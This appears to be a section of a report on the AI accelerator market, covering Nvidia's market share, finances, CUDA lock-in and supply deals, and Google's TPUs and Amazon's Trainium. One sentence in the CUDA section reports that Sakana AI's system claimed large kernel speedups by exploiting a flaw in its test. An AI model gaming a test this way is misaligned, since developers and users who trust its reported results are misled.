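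Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (August 2026) gives a much higher figure for Nvidia, about 90% of the market for AI accelerators. It doesn't define the market, but Epoch AI's estimates for the third quarter of 2025 show how both figures could be right.

Nvidia sold 61% of the computing power in that quarter. Its chips cost far more for the same computing power than its rivals' do: about $17,000 per H100-equivalent for a B300, compared with about $4,400 for Google's sixth-generation TPU. As a result, Nvidia took 77% of the money. Google and Amazon made their chips mainly for their own data centres, so a count of chips on sale to other companies would leave them out. Without them, Nvidia's share of the money was 87%, close to the 90% in the article. (These sums use estimates from before the Trainium2 revision, which would raise the first two percentages by one to three points.)

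The 90% figure therefore reasonably indicates how few alternatives outside buyers had, while the 65% figure better measures Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing power. Huxiu also reports that Google now lets customers use TPUs outside its own cloud and data centres, so more TPUs will count as market sales and the gap between the two figures may narrow.

### How fast sales and the total are growing

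Epoch AI estimated, using data from January 2026, that the world's AI computing power had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every 7 months. In October 2026, it estimated that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every 9 months.

The first estimate, like the second, was fitted to quarterly sales, although it sounds like a growth rate for all the chips sold so far. Epoch AI's two estimates therefore differ mainly in the years they cover. The longer period includes 2023, when sales grew roughly sixfold as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

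The stock really did grow about 3.3-fold in the year to September 2025, from 5.0 to 16.5 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's January figures, while quarterly sales grew 2.9-fold. The reason it can grow faster than sales is easiest to see from a formula:

growth of the stock = 1 + (sales during the year ÷ stock at the start of the year)

Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, as sales added about 13.3 million H100-equivalents to an existing 6.7 million. After such a surge, the old stock is small compared with new sales, so the stock can grow faster than sales for a while. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, they would add about 33 million in 2026 and bring the stock to 53 million, 2.7 times the previous total. In 2027 they would add 83 million, and the stock would grow 2.6-fold. Its growth would get closer to 2.5-fold each year as chips from before 2025 became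 a smaller share of the total.

Epoch AI's total includes chips that owners have since retired. This makes little difference so far, because all the chips sold in 2022 and 2023 amount to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or 8% of the total at the end of 2025.

The growth in computing power sold comes from both higher spending and better chips. Epoch AI says Nvidia's AI sales settled at growth of about 70% a year after the jump in 2023. Together with the 49% annual gain in performance per dollar mentioned earlier, that gives 1.7 × 1.49, or about 2.5, which matches the yearly growth in computing power sold. With the same spending but no gain in performance per dollar, computing power sold would have grown only 1.7-fold a year, doubling about every 16 months instead of every 9. The match is partly luck, because the figures cover different periods and sets of buyers. Epoch AI's older estimate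 of 30% a year for performance per dollar would give 2.2.

The October data show some signs that growth has slowed further. These signs aren't statistically significant, and Epoch AI suggests they may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by July 2026. Rubin could well reverse the slowdown. Measured by 8-bit speed, each Rubin chip counts as about 8.8 H100s, compared with 2.5 for a Blackwell chip. By the start of December, Nvidia was shipping at least 72,000 Rubin chips a month. That is equivalent to about 640,000 H100s, or roughly four-fifths of the computing power Nvidia sold per month in the third quarter of 2025.

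### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

Epoch AI chose 8-bit speed for the conversion because developers now widely use 8-bit numbers for both training and inference. It says the choice seldom matters, because most chips double their speed when the numbers are half as long. Rubin is an exception: for a company that trains in 16 bits, one Rubin chip is worth about four H100s, less than half of Epoch AI's figure.

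The conversion doesn't include memory, so an H200 counts as one H100, although it produced nearly six times as many tokens in the earlier example of long conversations.

This matters more as companies use AI models as agents, which build up long histories as they work. SemiAnalysis explains that such work strains the capacity of a chip's HBM, so operators must move part of the key-value cache to slower memory. Tests with a single prompt of fixed length mostly miss this problem. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI systems, therefore built a test that replays the recorded work of coding agents. It measures how many agents a system can run at once before their answers become too slow, and reports the result per megawatt.

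The growth rates mentioned earlier, 4.6-fold in a year for agentic inference and 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing power, come from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI combined an index of inference performance with its sales data. On average, then, an H100-equivalent could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, likely because newer chips have larger, faster memories and faster links between chips.

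H100-equivalents are still useful for comparing how much arithmetic is available for training, but they have badly understated the recent growth in capacity for running agents. Demand may still be growing faster than capacity. In May 2026, Epoch AI judged that a shortage was probably near if trends continued, particularly for work with long histories.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. They rent them from cloud companies, and Epoch AI's ownership data list rented chips under the cloud company, according to its *FAQ*. In those data, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. All Chinese companies together had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips and any computing power they rented abroad.

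The picture is quite different for use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025, covering research, training and inference:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
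| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The estimate for OpenAI has the best support. The company disclosed a data centre capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, and Epoch AI converted this into chips by assuming that OpenAI used the same mix of chip models that Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation, from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion and the going rental prices, gives 1.64 million chips. The estimate for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI allows for a larger error in this estimate because the source is a competitor.

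Google has the widest gap between the computing power it owns and the amount its AI lab uses. It owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, but the lab, DeepMind, probably used less than half of them. Google says about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers such as Anthropic as well as companies that pay to use Google's models. Some of the rest runs the systems that choose advertisements and recommend content.

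The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million that were probably in operation. If chips took two quarters to install, the developers' share was about half. The rest went to smaller AI developers, openly available models, image and video generation, recommendation systems and scientific work, though nobody has a full breakdown.

The leading developers use only part of the world's AI computing power, so theirs can grow faster than the supply of chips if they take a larger share. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's stock grew in 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, the top two developers start with 20% of the stock and quadruple their computing power every year while the stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

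If the stock grows only 2.5-fold a year, then by the same calculation the share would double in about a year and a half and reach 80% in about three years. After that, the leading developers could add computing power only about as fast as the chip industry supplied it.

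## How Nvidia keeps its lead

In late 2025, computing power cost about four times as much on Nvidia's newest chips as on Google's TPUs, and Nvidia's revenue has doubled since then. Nvidia can charge so much partly because its customers have built their work around its software and racks, and partly because it has reserved a large share of the parts that every chip designer needs. The evidence that Nvidia's software keeps its biggest customers from switching is weaker than people often assume.

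### The accounts

Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. Rubin accounted for about $20 billion. The table shows Nvidia's results in billions of dollars. The two earlier data-centre figures are calculated from the growth rates it reported.

| | Quarter to October 2026 | Previous quarter | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
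| Revenue | 115.8 | 96.2 | 57.0 |
| Data-centre revenue | 107.6 | about 89 | about 51 |
| Gross margin | 74.8% | 75.0% | 73.4% |
| Operating expenses | 9.2 | 8.4 | 5.8 |
| Operating income | 77.5 | 63.7 | 36.0 |
| Net income | 65.3 | 59.7 | 31.9 |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying for production. Nvidia's was 74.8%, which means it spent about $29 billion making products that it sold for $115.8 billion. Operating expenses, which include research and design, took only another 8% of revenue.

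Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of the data-centre revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. The other $47.5 billion came from specialised AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses, whose purchases nearly tripled in a year. These figures imply that sales to hyperscalers grew by about 70% and that their share of data-centre revenue fell from 69% to 56%. This makes Nvidia less dependent on the companies that design their own chips, though the change is smaller than it looks because some AI clouds rent their Nvidia chips to hyperscalers.

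For the next quarter, Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion and a gross margin of only 71 to 72%, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. The forecast includes no revenue from data-centre processors in China. At the midpoint of the forecast range, revenue would rise by 12%, but revenue per week would rise by only about 4% because the quarter has an extra week. Production costs would rise by more than 25%, from $29 billion to $37 billion.

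Shilov reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028, roughly calendar year 2027. Memory, the most expensive component, probably accounts for much of the increase in costs. Rubin may also be adding to them, because a new product is often more expensive to make in its first months.

### What the margin means for one chip

Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, with a range of $5,700 to $7,300, based on the cost of its components. The price then depends on the margin:

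price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A 75% margin on the B200 implies a price of $25,600, four times the production cost, and an 80% margin implies $32,000, five times the cost. Epoch AI trusts this method less than estimates based on financial reports, because outsiders don't know Nvidia's margin on the B200. In March 2024 Jensen Huang said the chip would sell for $30,000 to $40,000, which would mean a margin of 79 to 84%.

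By the same formula, the margin can fall even if Nvidia earns just as much on each chip. Suppose more expensive memory adds $1,000 to the cost of a B200, and Nvidia raises the price by the same amount, from $25,600 to $26,600. It still earns $19,200 per chip, but the margin drops from 75% to 72%. To keep the margin at 75%, Nvidia would have to raise the price by $4,000. The forecast of 71 to 72% is roughly consistent with Nvidia passing on higher costs without its usual markup, although other explanations fit too.

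Such a high margin attracts competitors. A rival with the same production cost could charge $12,800, half of Nvidia's lower price, and still have a margin of 50%. A hyperscaler could also design its own chip and have a partner such as Broadcom supply it. If the partner took a 60% margin, the chip would cost $16,000. On an order of 100,000 chips, the hyperscaler would save between $1 billion and $1.6 billion compared with buying from Nvidia, enough to employ many engineers. Both comparisons assume that the new chip does as much useful work as a B200.

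Nvidia's size makes it hard for smaller companies to take advantage of this opening. A rival with a tenth of Nvidia's revenue would have to spend 79% of it to match Nvidia's operating expenses of $9.2 billion a quarter, so it would make an operating loss even with a 75% gross margin. Google and Amazon are better placed because they can pay for chip design out of what they save on their own data centres.

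### CUDA and the cost of leaving it

In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, the software that lets programmers use its GPUs for general calculations. CUDA includes an extended version of the C++ programming language, a compiler that translates programs into instructions for the chip, and libraries of ready-made routines. A routine that runs on the GPU is called a kernel. Fast kernels are hard to write because the programmer has to plan which numbers to keep in the small memory near each core and when to fetch the next ones.

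Most AI developers describe their model in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls Nvidia's libraries to do the matrix multiplications, so they never have to write a kernel. PyTorch can also call AMD's libraries, and a compiler called XLA can translate a model for Google's TPUs. A model built from standard parts may therefore need few changes to run on another company's chip. It is harder to move the software around the model, such as custom kernels and the code that divides work among thousands of chips. Engineers also have to learn how the new system fails.

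Code that runs on a rival chip also has to run fast. Suppose the rival chip has the same peak speed as Nvidia's and costs 20% less, but its less polished software gets only 60% as much work out of the chip. Each token then costs 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or 1.33 times as much as on Nvidia's chip. The rival chip would need to reach 80% of the Nvidia chip's actual speed to break even.

Hand-tuning can more than double the share of a chip's speed that a program uses. In 2024, Jay Shah, Tri Dao and colleagues found that FlashAttention-2, a popular set of kernels for one of the main steps in a transformer, used only 35% of the H100's peak speed. Their new version, FlashAttention-3, was written for the H100 and reached 75%. A rival's chips need the same kind of work, and Nvidia has had many more outside programmers doing it. But FlashAttention-2 was already CUDA code, and it still had to be rewritten to run fast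 on the H100. Because Nvidia's customers have to rewrite their fastest kernels for each new generation anyway, switching to another company's chip adds less work than it would if their old kernels ran just as well on new Nvidia chips.

Whether a move is worthwhile depends mostly on how much the buyer spends. For a move to pay for itself within a year:

minimum yearly spending on chips = cost of moving the code ÷ share of spending saved

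If moving code off CUDA costs $5 million and the new chips save 20%, a buyer would need to spend at least $25 million a year on chips to recover the cost within a year. Hyperscalers spend far more than that, but most universities and small companies spend less. Small customers should therefore be much less likely than large ones to leave CUDA.

The largest developers' behaviour fits this. Google trains its models on TPUs, and Anthropic uses Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. TechPowerUp reports that Nvidia expanded Anthropic's access to Blackwell and Rubin chips during the quarter and is working with the company on future designs. Anthropic already has software that runs on other chips, so CUDA can't be the main reason it uses Nvidia's. It more likely needs all the computing power it can get, or finds Nvidia's chips better for some of its work.

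Moving code to other companies' chips is also getting easier. Triton, a language that OpenAI released in 2021, lets programmers write a kernel once and compile it for both Nvidia and AMD GPUs. AMD's HIP resembles CUDA closely enough that a tool can translate much of the code automatically. By 2024, Nvidia's CUDA licence barred users from decompiling finished programs to run them on other companies' chips, but it doesn't stop a company from rewriting its own source code.

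AI models are well suited to translating kernels because the new kernel's output can be checked against the original's and its speed is easy to measure, but the tests have to be reliable. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI system had sped up some kernels by a factor of 10 to 100, then admitted that the system had exploited a flaw in the test. AI models have become much better at programming since then. If they cut the cost of the move in the example from $5 million to $500,000, the move would pay off for anyone spending $2.5 million a year. Nvidia's engineers can use the same models to speed up their own kernels, so cheaper translation won't necessarily close the gap in speed.

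### Selling the whole rack

*What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) argues that Nvidia's real protection has always been the systems, software and supply chain around the chip, rather than the chip itself. The rack is the clearest example. Nvidia bought Mellanox, a maker of data-centre networking equipment, for about $7 billion in 2020, and now designs a rack's GPUs, CPUs, switches and network cards to work together. A customer who replaces the GPUs with another company's chips usually has to replace the fast links between them too, and adapt the software that depends on those links.

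Racks also bring in more money per GPU. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis estimates of $3.2 million to $3.5 million for a GB200 rack, or $44,000 to $49,000 for each of its 72 GPUs. HSBC analysts estimate only $2.6 million per rack, or about $36,000 per GPU. Part of the price covers networking.

Based on revenue figures collected by Epoch AI, networking's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell from 25% in fiscal 2023 to 11% in fiscal 2025, when customers were mostly buying Hopper servers with eight GPUs. The share rose again as customers switched to Blackwell racks. In the quarter to October 2025, networking revenue was $8.2 billion, up 162% in a year, according to Alpha Spread. That was about 16% of data-centre revenue.

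A standard rack is also faster to deploy. Kerravala reports that hyperscalers got Rubin racks into production in about a month, half the time Blackwell took. For a buyer short of computing power, a month's delay can easily cost more than a modest discount would save.

The largest customers depend least on this service. Google connects its TPUs with its own network, and many buyers have other companies assemble their Nvidia servers. Nvidia has responded with its NVLink Fusion programme, which lets other companies' chips use its links and racks. It is also working with the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek to bring custom chips into these systems. Nvidia loses the GPU sale in such cases but can still sell most of the surrounding equipment.

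Nvidia also says its systems won every test in the latest round of MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark. That is good evidence that its hardware and software work well together at scale, but weaker evidence about its rivals, because companies choose which tests to enter.

### Reserving supply years ahead

Nvidia's supply commitments, which are promises to buy parts and manufacturing capacity in the future, rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter. At that quarter's rate of spending on production, $390 billion would last more than three years, but Nvidia will use it up sooner because it now expects revenue to grow by roughly 75% in fiscal 2028. Kerravala reports that Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the supply agreements run to the end of the decade.

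Most of the earlier $279 billion came from long-term contracts with the three HBM makers (정, 2026, *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달"*). A memory factory takes years to build and is hard to use for anything else, so its owner wants to be sure of a buyer before building it. Nvidia has the cash and sales forecasts to promise to buy the memory, and in return it gets a claim on the output. A smaller rival with an excellent chip design may still be unable to get enough memory for it. Nvidia is also making plans with companies that package and test chips, including Amkor and King Yuan, and with makers of the boards that chips sit on, such as Ibiden and Unimicron.

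While parts are scarce, this is probably a stronger advantage than CUDA, because software can't make up for missing memory. But it hasn't shut out every competitor. Google's share of the computing power sold seems to have held steady, so Google and Broadcom must be getting the parts they need.

The contracts would become a burden if demand fell. This happened on a small scale in spring 2025, when the US government began to require licences for the H20, a chip made for China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use. If a tenth of its present commitments became worthless, the loss would be $39 billion, or 60% of its latest quarterly net income.

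### A new product every year

Nvidia's roadmap has Rubin Ultra in 2027 and a new generation called Feynman in 2028. Because of this yearly schedule, a rival has to design its chip to compete with one that doesn't exist yet. If performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, as Epoch AI estimates for recent years, a company that needs two years to bring a chip to market must plan for 2.2 times today's performance per dollar to match the competition. If the chip is six months late, it will be about 18% behind.

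Publishing the roadmap early also gives customers a reason to wait for Nvidia's next chip instead of switching to a competitor's. Since each generation runs CUDA, customers who stay with Nvidia can keep most of their code.

Nvidia releases chips every year, but new designs still take about seven quarters. AMD has also moved to yearly releases. Frequent launches are expensive because each one requires new production lines and testing while the previous product is still selling well. The yearly cycle helps Nvidia most against start-ups, which can rarely afford to design the next chip before they have sold the current one.

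### Investments in customers and the Hugging Face purchase

Nvidia also invests in companies that buy or rent its chips. In September 2025 it signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the company installed Nvidia systems. Two months later it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of Nvidia-powered computing from Microsoft's cloud. Nvidia also owns part of CoreWeave, and in 2025 it agreed to pay for capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell to others.

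Such deals are cheap for a company with Nvidia's margin. If it invests $10 billion in a customer that spends all the money on Nvidia's products, Nvidia gets back about $7.5 billion in gross profit and keeps the shares. The danger is that its sales then depend on customers that can only pay with its help. Shilov reports that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion. Subtracting the supply commitments leaves about $150 billion in commitments to customers. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's cloud service mostly runs on chips that Nvidia has sold to other companies and rents back.

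Competition authorities worry that an investor that also controls scarce chips could favour the companies it partly owns. In June 2024, France's competition authority raised concerns about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave and about the industry's dependence on CUDA. After the OpenAI announcement, Nvidia responded to similar concerns by saying every customer would remain a priority, with or without an equity stake. Outsiders can't easily check this because Nvidia doesn't publish how it allocates chips.

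In 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, which runs the best-known website for sharing open AI models. Nvidia says the purchase will help the site grow and make AI more open and accessible. Hugging Face also maintains Transformers, a software library that many developers use to run those models, and supports chips from AMD, Google, Amazon and Intel. Under Nvidia's ownership, Hugging Face could release new features for Nvidia's chips first and let support for the others fall behind. That would strengthen CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, at the level where developers can now switch to other chips most easily.

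Regulators have opposed one of Nvidia's past acquisitions and allowed another. The US Federal Trade Commission sued in 2021 to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, whose processor designs many of Nvidia's rivals use, and Nvidia gave up the purchase two months later. In 2024 the European Commission allowed Nvidia to buy Run:ai, which makes software for sharing GPUs among users, partly because customers had alternatives. Hugging Face resembles Arm in that Nvidia's rivals rely on it to be neutral. But much of its software is open source, so competitors could copy it and carry on. Attracting the website's millions of users would be much harder.

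Nvidia has faced other antitrust questions in the US and China. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that US Justice Department officials were concerned that Nvidia made it hard to switch suppliers and penalised buyers who also used rival chips. Nvidia said it wins on merit and that customers can choose whatever suits them best. In September 2025, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken Chinese antitrust law in connection with its purchase of Mellanox. Nvidia said it followed the law in all respects.

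To prove these allegations, a regulator would need evidence about Nvidia's conduct, such as threats to delay deliveries or discounts only for customers who buy nothing from competitors. High margins and a large market share aren't enough, since a company with a better product and scarce supply would have both.

### Huang's resignation and return

Huang, who co-founded Nvidia, resigned on 12 November 2026, and Kress became interim chief executive. The board's chair, Harvey Jones, told investors that Huang resigned after the disclosure of personal behaviour that didn't meet the company's code of conduct. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair* reported that he resigned during an investigation into his relationship with a woman whom US intelligence agencies suspected of spying for China, which remains an allegation.

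On 17 November, Jones said the board did not intend to bring Huang back. Six days later, it voted unanimously to do so. *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the board said input from the US government had made it confident he posed no national security risk. Nvidia also restored his seat on the board.

Customers saw little change in those eleven days. Deliveries continued, Nvidia raised its sales forecast, and Kress said that customers and suppliers fully supported the company. But customers place orders many months ahead, so a loss of confidence wouldn't show up in them so soon. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reported that smaller rivals had started to win customers over before Huang left and that his departure was likely to help them. His return removes some of the pressure on Nvidia, but his departure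 has given customers a new reason to want a second supplier.

Investors reacted more strongly. By 17 November, Nvidia's shares had fallen more than 36% in a month (Oreskovic 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*), although that month began well before the resignation. They rose roughly 30% at the opening on the day Huang returned (Combs 2026, *Jensen Huang 'honoured to return' to Nvidia*).

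The episode leaves questions about oversight. Nvidia delayed filing its full quarterly report with the US securities regulator, and an investigation was still under way when Huang came back. The board had also relied on the US government's view of his security risk, and the same government decides which chips Nvidia may export. Export enforcement was already sensitive for Nvidia because of allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, had helped Chinese companies get around the controls.

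## Custom chips from Google, Amazon and other large buyers

About three-quarters of Nvidia's revenue is gross profit, so a company that buys hundreds of thousands of accelerators a year can save billions of dollars by designing its own. Google has designed its own chips for more than a decade, and Amazon now runs over a million of its own. Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI started later. Google has also begun to sell its chips to other companies, including some of its main competitors in AI.

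### When designing a chip pays off

The cost of designing a chip is much the same whether the company makes a thousand of them or a million. The design pays for itself once the savings on individual chips add up to that cost:

chips needed to break even = fixed design cost ÷ saving per chip

For example, if the design costs $1 billion and each chip saves $10,000, the company needs 100,000 chips to break even. Google's main supplier shipped that many in less than two weeks in the third quarter of 2026. A company that needed only 5,000 chips would save $50 million on them, for a net loss of $950 million.

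The formula leaves out delay, which can wipe out the saving. Suppose the custom chip costs $16,000 and Nvidia charges $26,000 for the same amount of computing power. If Nvidia's performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, its price for that computing power falls to about $21,300 in six months and $17,450 in a year. A custom chip that is six months late then saves $5,300 per unit and needs about 190,000 units to break even. If it is a year late, it needs almost 700,000. The Information reported in June 2025 that Microsoft's Maia chip had slipped by at least six months.

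Software adds to the fixed cost. A team of 500 engineers at $500,000 a year each would cost another $1 billion over four years, which doubles the break-even volume. The design can also fail. If one project in four fails, the volume has to be a third higher for projects to break even on average. Reuters has reported that Meta dropped an early inference chip after a disappointing small trial and instead ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs in 2022.

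A company with its own chip can bargain harder with Nvidia. A 5% discount on $20 billion of Nvidia chips is worth $1 billion, enough to pay for designing the chip in the example even if the company never used it. SemiAnalysis estimated in November 2025 that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips because it could threaten to use Google's. That figure is hard to check, since Nvidia was also investing in OpenAI at the time.

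Large buyers design their own chips to suit their own systems as well as to save money. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* says the company designs its chips together with its networks, software and models, so each can suit the others. Nvidia, by contrast, has to build for many customers whose models differ.

### How a TPU multiplies matrices

The grid of multiply-and-add units at the centre of a TPU is a systolic array, in which numbers move from each cell to the next at every tick of the clock. A tiny example shows how it works. Suppose a layer takes in two numbers, 3 and 5, and produces two outputs. The first should be 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26 and the second 3 × 1 + 5 × 6 = 33. The chip first loads the four weights into a grid:

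| | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| Row for the input 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Row for the input 5 | 4 | 6 |

- **Tick 1:** The 3 enters the top-left cell, which multiplies it by 2 and sends the result, 6, down. The 3 itself moves right.
- **Tick 2:** The top-right cell multiplies the 3 by 1 and sends 3 down. Meanwhile the 5 enters the bottom-left cell, which multiplies it by 4, adds the 6 from above and puts out 26.
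- **Tick 3:** The 5 reaches the bottom-right cell, which multiplies it by 6, adds the 3 from above and puts out 33.

The next pair of inputs can follow one tick behind, without waiting for the first pair to finish. In a grid of 256 × 256 cells, the first list of numbers takes 511 ticks to pass through, and each further list adds only one. Each cell works for just one tick in 511 when there is a single list, but a batch of 1,000 lists takes 1,510 ticks and each cell works for 1,000 of them, or about 66% of the time. A chip can raise that share further by starting on the next matrix before the last one has finished.

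Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* explains how a TPU reuses data without constantly going back to memory. In its large grid, 256 cells use each input, and running totals go straight from one cell to the next. This saves energy and leaves more of the chip for arithmetic. But the grid can do little except multiply matrices, so a TPU has separate units for other steps.

### Separate chips for training and inference

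In April 2026 Google announced two versions of its eighth-generation TPU, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. Google had sold cheaper and more powerful TPUs side by side before, but this was the first time it had split a generation between training and inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*. The table compares the two chips with Nvidia's Rubin. The figures for Google's chips are from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), and those for Rubin are from Nvidia's current product page, which lists less bandwidth than the 22 TB/s Nvidia gave in January.

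| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit PFLOP/s | 12.6 | 10.1 | 35 |
| HBM | 216 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 6.5 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| Chips in one fast-linked group | 9,600 | 1,024 | 72 |

The 8i has less arithmetic capacity and more memory bandwidth than the 8t because decode consists mostly of reading memory. With 4-bit weights, the 8i needs a batch of about 290 tokens to keep its arithmetic units busy, and the 8t needs about 480. The 8i also has 384 megabytes of SRAM, a very fast memory on the chip itself, three times as much as the 8t has. That isn't enough to hold even one of the one-gigabyte conversation caches in the earlier example, but 1,024 linked chips have about 390 gigabytes in total.

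The links between chips differ too. Google connects 8t chips in a 3D torus, a block in which each chip is linked to its six nearest neighbours and the chips on opposite faces are also joined. This works well for training, where much of the traffic is between neighbours. The longest route is to a chip halfway round the block in all three directions, which takes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops in a block of 8 × 8 × 16 chips.

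Mixture-of-experts models often have to send data between distant chips, so long routes slow down every token. To shorten these routes, Google uses a layout it calls Boardfly for the 8i. Four chips share a board, eight boards form a group with direct links between all of them, and optical switches connect 36 groups. The longest route is seven hops instead of 16. Gupta and Mugazambi say this reduces delays by up to 50% in communication-heavy work. The layout has room for 1,152 chips, of which up to 1,024 are active.

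Google added two more versions on 9 November. The 8i Max puts two chips in one package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*. It has twice the computing power and memory of the 8i, and Dotson (2026) explains in *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* that the extra memory is for models with very long contexts. The 8tx isolates sensitive data in a secure area while the chip works on it, which Google hopes will attract governments and regulated companies.

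In mid-November, Google Cloud still listed all four as "coming soon". The newest TPU customers could rent freely was the seventh-generation Ironwood.

### Broadcom's role and the number of TPUs

Google decides the overall architecture of a TPU. Broadcom, an American chip company, turns it into a physical layout, has TSMC make the chips and sells them to Google. This saves Google from developing all that expertise itself, but it is expensive. Epoch AI estimates that an Ironwood chip costs $4,600 to $5,500 to make and that Google pays about $12,000. On a million chips, Broadcom would make a gross profit of about $7 billion.

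Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, has denied that the margin on custom AI chips is as low as 45 to 50%. His denial may reassure investors, but it also shows Google how much it could save by using another supplier. In December 2025, the Taiwanese company MediaTek joined Google's eighth-generation TPU programme, ending the exclusive role Broadcom had held since 2015. By June 2026, Tan had conceded that Broadcom was losing some of Google's business, according to a Macquarie analysis cited in TechNews' *博通坦言 TPU 丟單，客戶 Google 朝供應商多元化發展* (2026).

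It isn't clear which company designs which of Google's two TPUs. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* links Broadcom with the 8t and MediaTek with the 8i. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, cited in TMTPost's *郭明錤：谷歌预计将调整TPU 8t与8i系列2027年出货比重*, links MediaTek with the 8t and Broadcom with the 8i.

The answer matters for Broadcom, because Kuo also reported in November that Google had cut its 2027 order for 8i chips by about a million, or 20%, and planned to order more 8t chips. Broadcom's shares fell 11%, according to Seyfferth's *Google soll 2027 ein Fünftel weniger Broadcom-Chips bestellen* (2026). Kuo says Google made the cut because parts and electricity are short and it wants to put developing its best models first. If so, the cut is weak evidence about demand for TPUs. Broadcom is hardly in trouble. Its AI chip revenue more than tripled in a year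 to $16.7 billion in the quarter that ended in early August, according to CFi.CN's *谷歌砍博通2027年AI芯片大单 增长前景承压* (2026). It also has an agreement to design and supply TPUs until 2031.

Epoch AI estimates that about 800,000 TPUs, or 2 million H100-equivalents, shipped in the third quarter of 2026. Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that the number of chips grew by about 65% from the previous quarter and their total computing power doubled. The average chip's computing power therefore rose from about 2.1 H100-equivalents to 2.5.

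An Ironwood chip counts as only 2.3, so Broadcom had probably begun to ship the eighth generation, though rounding could also explain the difference. That timing would fit Epoch AI's observation that TPUs usually go into production around the time of their announcement or earlier, and that Google's production lines switch from one model to the next with little overlap. The estimate covers only Broadcom, so it excludes any chips that MediaTek supplied.

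Peddie's *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* forecasts about 4 million TPUs in 2026. Broadcom shipped roughly 1.3 million in the second and third quarters, so reaching 4 million would take another 2.7 million in the other two, which looks unlikely. An expert cited in Third Bridge's *Wrapping up 2025* expected 2 to 3 million, which looks much closer. For 2028, forecasts range from 7 million in Peddie's article to 15 million in TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026).

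### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015 and uses it to develop its Trainium chips, which do inference as well as training. A Trainium chip is built around systolic arrays, like a TPU, but its arrays are smaller. Trainium2 has eight cores, each with a 128 × 128 grid of cells and separate units for simpler operations. Smaller grids waste less capacity on matrices that don't fit them evenly, but they reuse each number they fetch fewer times.

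According to Amazon's specifications, Trainium2 does about 1.3 PFLOP/s on 8-bit numbers and has 96 gigabytes of HBM with a bandwidth of 2.9 terabytes per second. It has two-thirds of an H100's arithmetic speed but almost 90% of its bandwidth, so it is relatively better at decode. At 8 bits, it needs a batch of about 225 tokens to keep its arithmetic units busy, compared with 295 for an H100. Amazon puts 16 chips in a server and can link four servers into a group of 64 chips.

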